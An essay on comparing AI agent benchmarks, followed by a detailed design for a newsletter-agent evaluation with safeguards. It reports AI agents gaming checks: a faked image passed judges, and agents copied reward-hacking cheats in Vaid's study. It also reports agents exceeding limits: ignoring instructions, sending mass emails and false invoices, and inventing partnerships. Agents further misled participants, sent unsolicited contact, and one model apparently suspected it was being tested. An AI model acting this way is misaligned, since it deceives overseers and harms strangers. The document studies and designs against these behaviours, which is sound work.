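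*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### Do different measures agree?

Two tests that measure the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order. The four models below include Claude Fable 5.2 and one of OpenAI's two recent Astra models.

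| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | About 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | Claude |
| Epoch AI's own work, November | 82% | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Claude |
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | $9,628 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| Make Me a Million-Bench, average profit | −$203 | −$89 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | OpenAI |

Claude was ahead on work someone had specified, and OpenAI's models were ahead at running businesses. Differences between model versions don't explain this, because each Astra model lost one comparison and won one.

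The business results are weak evidence that professional work and business require separate abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead in the real contest was small enough to be luck, and the model sold nothing. The simulated result is statistically stronger, but Claude's suspicion that it was in a test may have lowered its score. The gap on the Remote Labor Index is about five standard errors if both models attempted all 240 projects, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in Epoch AI's results is harder to judge because, if the November round was about as small as October's, one very good or very bad result could move an average by several points.

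Two or three models are also too few to show whether two tests rank models similarly. Two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six, but five models only one time in 120.

Even perfect agreement between two tests wouldn't prove that both were valid, because they could share a flaw. If two sets of judges favor polished presentation, their rankings will match whether or not the work is sound. Two tests can also rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. It ranked models almost as people did (a correlation of 0.90) but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice that the picture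 didn't match the 3D model.

Disagreement between tests can be useful when differences in their tasks explain it. In fall 2025, two tests gave very different impressions of AI's ability to do professional work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that human raters on OpenAI's GDPval preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 2.5% of projects. GDPval gave models detailed instructions for self-contained tasks, while the Remote Labor Index used freelance projects that had vaguer briefs and often required video, audio or 3D models. The results are consistent if the models could write a good document from clear instructions but couldn't handle these vaguer, often multimedia projects.

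A model's ranking also depends on which fields are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, the opposite of Epoch AI's result. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Someone who uses an AI to write research reports has little reason to prefer their ranking to Epoch AI's.

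Narrower comparisons may be more reliable. Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, although it ranked first. Lee found a similar pattern in the previous version (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the index's software benchmarks. Two organizations using different tasks found the same relative weakness, which is better evidence than both ranking Astra first.

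These differences also limit what success on one task shows about another. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. An agent that completes a 30-hour project may therefore fail at a one-hour project in the same collection.

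### Do benchmarks mislead, or do readers expect too much?

On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski and his colleague Greg Burnham disagreed about how much real-world impact to expect from a high benchmark score. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy than he saw when models scored 50%. He accepts that he was naive, but he also thinks there is a pattern in which designers try to capture something broad, models do very well, and the practical benefit falls short. It may be inherently hard to fit long, complicated work into a benchmark.

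Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replied that people expect too much from benchmarks. Unless it cheated, a model that does well on GPQA can answer similar self-contained science questions, but the test was never meant to show how much the model would help a working scientist. He also thinks high scores did point to something important. Companies have invested enormous sums in AI and customers pay for it, even if the effects came later and in a different form than people expected.

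Adamczewski's problem with this answer is that nobody knows how similar a task has to be. OpenAI presented GDPval as something like a leading indicator of automation, but he saw little sign of its high scores in productivity statistics. Burnham partly blamed the name, and said it would have been foolish to expect automation based on tests of such self-contained tasks. But OpenAI chose the name and made the claim, so both it and its readers expected too much.

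Companies need time to adopt a new tool and reorganize work around it, so slow economic change doesn't show that the scores were wrong. It would be a fairer test if designers wrote down, before any model reached a high score, what changes they expected to follow and by when.

Hong and colleagues, who include Burnham, offer another explanation for the gap. An employer would have rejected or revised every output in their October test, so a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. On this view, a rise from 40% to 65% may save little work, while a much smaller rise lets the employer hand a task to the AI if it brings the output up to the required standard. Epoch AI had already seen this happen with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it.

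## How would one design such an evaluation from start to finish?

Suppose a small research team wants to know whether an AI agent can build a newsletter that strangers keep reading. The example and its figures are invented, except for figures from a named source.

AI Village has tried something similar, with an audience that included the project's own viewers. Its most popular newsletter, by Claude Opus 4.5, had 106 subscribers when AI Village published its review. The review doesn't include how many of them kept reading.

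The team's first draft has the same weakness. An agent gets $500 and 30 days, and its score is the number of subscribers at the end.

### The ability and the claim

The team starts by writing down the claim it wants a good result to support: "This agent can turn strangers who are curious about a subject into lasting readers, and does so better than a program that only copies headlines."

The claim doesn't cover finding those strangers. The team will buy the advertising itself, because an agent that recruits its own readers can spam people or recruit fans of the project. This means a good result won't show whether the agent can promote a newsletter.

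Researchers have used advertising to reach strangers before. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a test of 2,000 ads on X, each made by two people or by a person and an AI. The researchers measured clicks and how much of the advertised document people viewed, and they put five ads in each of 400 campaigns to keep the audiences from overlapping. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) reports a similar test with 1,152 ads. X's software still influenced who saw which ad, so two ads could reach different kinds of people. The newsletter team avoids this by running one shared ad for each subject and using a program to send each visitor at random to one of several sign-up pages.

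### The main outcome and an early sign

The main outcome is the number of people who press a button to keep the newsletter 90 days after the first issue. A subscription ends unless the reader presses the button, so people who have forgotten about the newsletter don't count as readers. The button is on a web page rather than in the email because security software sometimes follows links in emails. The team decided not to count opened emails because some email programs load images automatically, which registers as an "open" even if nobody looks.

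The offer has to be honest, so the team will send four more issues to everyone who accepts it.

The team counts lasting readers per 100 visitors rather than per 100 subscribers. Otherwise an agent could score well by writing a sign-up page that puts off all but the keenest visitors, since nearly all of those who subscribed would stay.

The team's surrogate is the share of visitors who click on an article in at least two of the first four issues. The team publishes this figure after a month and labels it provisional. Teasing headlines could raise early clicks and then wear readers out, so the team will later check whether newsletters with similar early figures kept similar numbers of readers in every group.

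### The comparisons

Each subject gets four newsletters with the same page layout and sending day.

| Writer | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The new agent | It is the system under test |
| A program that mails links to five recent articles | It shows how many readers the subject attracts without any new writing |
| An older model in the same scaffold | It shows how much the newer model adds |
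| A freelance writer with two paid hours per issue | It shows whether the agent does the job as well as a person |

Every agent starts with an empty memory and can't see the other newsletters, partly because agents can pick up bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. Still, if the newsletter agents shared notes, one agent's trick could spread to all the other newsletters.

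### How many newsletters?

The team counts each newsletter, rather than each reader, as one independent result, because one writer's bad idea affects all of that writer's readers. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) applies the same principle by comparing whole runs instead of individual agents or people.

The team expects about 6 lasting readers per 100 visitors. It guesses that the standard deviation between newsletters will be 3 if each gets 200 visitors, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3. The usual power calculation gives

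n = 7.84 × (3² + 3²) / 3² ≈ 15.7,

so each group needs 16 newsletters, or 64 in all. They cover 16 subjects, which the team draws at random from a longer list. Four subjects start in each of four months, so that one unusual week can't decide the result.

The team could also buy more visitors for fewer newsletters, but that would cost more:

| Visitors per newsletter | Newsletters per group | Total cost |
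|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | $55,440 |
| 200 | 16 | $51,840 |
| 400 | 14 | $62,160 |

With 200 visitors, chance differences in who visits account for only about a third of the variance. The rest comes from differences between the newsletters, which more visitors would not reduce.

### Budget and duration

Each visitor costs $1.50 in advertising, so advertising the four newsletters on one subject costs $1,200. For each issue, the freelancer earns $80 and each of the two agents can use up to $20 of computing. The writing budget for 13 weekly issues and the four promised extras is therefore $2,040. The total is $3,240 per subject, or $51,840 for all 16, not including staff time.

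The team tells the agents their budget and records how much they spend, because agents may leave much of it unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents spent less than half the money and stopped hours before the deadline, although their own reviewing tools had never rated the work acceptable. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. If a newsletter agent has $20 for each issue, spends $2 and does badly, readers of the results should know that it left $18 unused.

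For each subject, the team allows a week for advertising, 90 days for the newsletter and a week for readers to press the button. With four monthly starts, the test takes about six and a half months.

### Rules of conduct

Written instructions aren't enough. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers and on how long to spend exploring. The newsletter team therefore builds as many rules as it can into the software:

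- The mailing tool sends issues only to people who have confirmed their own subscription, and it hides their addresses from the agent.
- It sends one issue a week. The agent may also answer readers who write to it first.
- The agent can't take payments, offer prizes or spend money outside its computing budget.

Software can't enforce honesty, so the team also bans invented people, partners, quotations and reader numbers. It leaves out medicine, law and investing because bad advice on those subjects could do serious harm. The freelancer follows the same rules.

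The team tells the agents the goal and the rules but doesn't mention the button. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Vaid tested programming, so the effect may be weaker for newsletters, but agents don't need to know about the button to write something worth reading.

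### What ends a run

A run normally ends after readers have had a week to respond. The team stops it early if the agent breaks a rule against making things up, if three subscribers complain, or if the mailing service objects. A person then sends readers a short explanation.

A run that ends early for one of these reasons scores zero and stays in the results, because leaving it out would raise the average score of a model that often breaks the rules. If the team's equipment fails for more than a week, the team replaces the subject in all four groups.

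Readers may also try to manipulate an agent. Kapoor and colleagues recount that staff at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the Project Vend agent into giving its products away. If a reader talks a newsletter agent into printing something false, the team counts that as the agent's mistake, because anyone who runs a newsletter has to deal with such readers.

### Computing the score

Let V be the number of visitors, K the number who keep the newsletter, C the number of complaints, and F the number of false statements that a reader might act on. Then

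score = 100 × (K − C − 2F) / V,

with a minimum of zero. To find F, fact-checkers read three random issues of each newsletter without knowing who wrote them.

For example, suppose a newsletter gets 200 visitors and 15 of them keep it (K). One reader complains (C), and the fact-checkers find one false statement (F). The score is 100 × (15 − 1 − 2)/200 = 6.0, compared with 7.5 before penalties. Counting a false statement as two lost readers is a judgment call, so the team publishes K, C and F separately to let others apply different weights.

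Costs are listed separately from the score because no single dollar value per reader would suit everyone. If the agent used $195 of computing and $20 of staff time over the 13 issues, each of its 15 lasting readers cost about $14. A freelancer with as many lasting readers would have cost $69 per reader.

### How an agent could game the first draft

The first draft counted subscribers after 30 days, and there are several ways to raise that number without writing anything good.

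| Trick | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Buy subscribers or use bots | The team supplies the visitors, and the agent can't pay anyone |
| Email strangers, or sign them up without asking | Only people who confirm their own subscription get mail |
| Claim "10,000 happy readers" or a famous partner | Inventing these ends the run with a score of zero |
| Offer a prize for signing up | The team bans prizes and counts readers after 90 days |

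These tricks are plausible because Bottleneck Labs' agents sent mass emails and false invoices when told to make money, and the AI Village's agents made up partnerships.

The revised version also has a loophole, because an agent could guess that there will be a final count and beg readers to stay subscribed. The team therefore writes the day-90 message itself and bans pleading for subscriptions. The team has no good rule against sensational writing, which may also keep people subscribed and is hard to distinguish from lively writing.

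### Publishing the plan first

Even with a fixed scoring formula, the team could mislead others or itself after seeing the results. It might report how many readers remained after 60 days because that figure looks better, or find a reason to drop the subject on which the agent did worst. Preregistration means publishing the plan before the results are known, so outsiders can notice such changes.

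*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. The experiment tested for anchoring, in which a model's estimates shift toward a number it has just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is usual in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who ran many versions and published only one could have supported any of these conclusions.

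In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompt, the computing limits, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rules for excluding data, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can still lie about that number, but a dated record makes lying riskier. Vaccaro also argues that preregistration is useful even when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar, because the low cost makes it easy to try many versions and hide most of them. Few people will spend $51,840 to rerun the newsletter test, so outsiders will depend even more on the original plan.

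An experiment on AI job interviews is an example of preregistration. In *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) planned to randomly assign job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them, with a person making every hiring decision. According to their registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, they submitted the registration on March 6, 2025, two days before the trial began, and it became public on March 10.

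*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports on a hiring study that received 70,884 applications, when about 27,000 were expected. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews raised the rate of job offers by 12%, and 18% more applicants started work and stayed at least a month.

The public plan also shows what Jabarian and Henkel left open. They listed nine key outcomes without choosing a main one, and they didn't say how long someone had to stay in the job to count as retained. Their later abstract, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which wasn't among the nine. A stricter plan would have left less room to choose among the results, though none of this makes them wrong. The newsletter team therefore names one outcome, one date and one main comparison, between the new agent and the copying program.

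Other researchers have used weaker forms of preregistration. Vaid committed a written protocol to the project's repository before each of 17 experiments, but will release the protocols only with the published article, so until then outsiders can't check that each protocol was written before its experiment.

A plan can allow for surprises by including the response in advance. The newsletter team guessed a standard deviation of 3, so its plan includes a rule that the team will add three more months if the standard deviation for the first month's newsletters is above 4. Each group would then have 28 newsletters, enough for a standard deviation of 4.

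### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked something basic, such as a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of costs. The newsletter test fully meets four of their six recommendations.

| Recommendation | In the newsletter test | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| State the construct | Turning curious strangers into lasting readers | Yes |
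| Record interventions | Staff note when, why and how they helped | Yes |
| Analyze and release logs | The team publishes logs without readers' names or messages | Partly |
| Monitor live | A second model checks each issue before it goes out | Yes |
| Rehearse | Two newsletters go to volunteers for four weeks | Partly |
| Report cost | Computing, pay and staff time appear next to the score | Yes |

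The logs can't be complete because readers' letters are private. Kirgis and colleagues similarly held back one agent's logs because the original paper wasn't public yet. Complete logs can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so whoever reads them may miss something.

Live monitoring can prevent harm, but it can also make an agent look better than it is. If the second model finds an invented quotation and a person removes it, readers see a better issue than the agent wrote. The team therefore cancels a dishonest issue instead of correcting it, and applies the usual penalty.

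The four-week rehearsal will reveal broken links and missing permissions, but it is too short to catch problems that arise in the third month. If the team also uses the rehearsal to choose between models, as Kirgis and colleagues did in theirs, the team has to say so in the plan.

### People who never agreed to take part

Subscribers can agree to join the study, but it also affects people who can't, such as a baker described unfairly in an issue or the staff who handle complaints at the mailing company.

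The sign-up page explains that the newsletter is part of a study and that either a person or an AI may be writing it, so people can decline before they sign up. The wording is the same for all four groups. Subscribers learn who wrote the newsletter only at the end, because knowing earlier might lead them to judge the writing by its author. By contrast, Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* reports that the AI agent in the job-interview trial told applicants what it was at the start of each interview.

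The limits on contact have to cover friendly messages too. In December 2025, an AI Village agent sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go. Willison, who examined the agent's records, explains that it found his email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a public code change. A mailing tool that refuses unconfirmed addresses would have prevented this, whereas a ban on buying address lists wouldn't have. Anyone mentioned in an issue can write to a staff member, who sends any correction to every subscriber within two days.

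The newsletter is free, so nobody needs a refund. If a later version charges for subscriptions, the team should make refunds easy, as Andon Labs did in its profit contest. It should also hold the money until the refund period ends and then compute the score. Correcting mistakes afterward is a poor substitute. Bottleneck Labs, for example, could void its agents' invoices only after strangers had received them.

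An independent ethics board should review the plan before the first advertisement appears. Jabarian and Henkel had approval two months before their trial. The team, rather than the AI, should also write all the information about the study. When the AI Village's agents recruited people for an experiment, staff had to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

Before starting, the team asks the advertising and mailing companies for permission. If the results suggest that spammers could use such agents to run newsletters in bulk, the team tells the companies four weeks before publication, as Kapoor and colleagues did with Apple.

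### The finished test

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an agent turn curious strangers into lasting newsletter readers? |
| Claim if it succeeds | It keeps more readers than a program that copies headlines. The test doesn't cover promotion or paid subscriptions. |
| Main outcome | People who press a button to keep the newsletter 90 days after the first issue |
| Early figure | Visitors who click on an article in at least two of the first four issues; provisional |
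| Groups | New agent, copying program, older model in the same scaffold, freelance writer |
| Size | 16 subjects, four newsletters on each, 200 random visitors per newsletter |
| Duration | 104 days per subject; four monthly starts; about six and a half months in all |
| Extension | Three more months if the first month's standard deviation is above 4 |
| Budget | $51,840 plus staff time; at most $20 of computing per issue |
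| Conduct | Confirmed subscribers only, one issue a week, no payments or prizes, no inventions, no pleading |
| Early end | A banned invention or plea, three complaints, or an objection from the mailing service; the run scores zero |
| Score | 100 × (K − C − 2F) / V, minimum zero, with K, C, F and costs reported separately |
| Analysis | Average difference between the new agent and the copying program across subjects, with a 95% interval; other comparisons are secondary |
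| Before the start | Ethics approval, companies' permission, a four-week rehearsal, a public plan |
| Afterwards | Four more issues for those who stay, the writer's identity for all subscribers, deletion of addresses, and publication of every result and the redacted logs |
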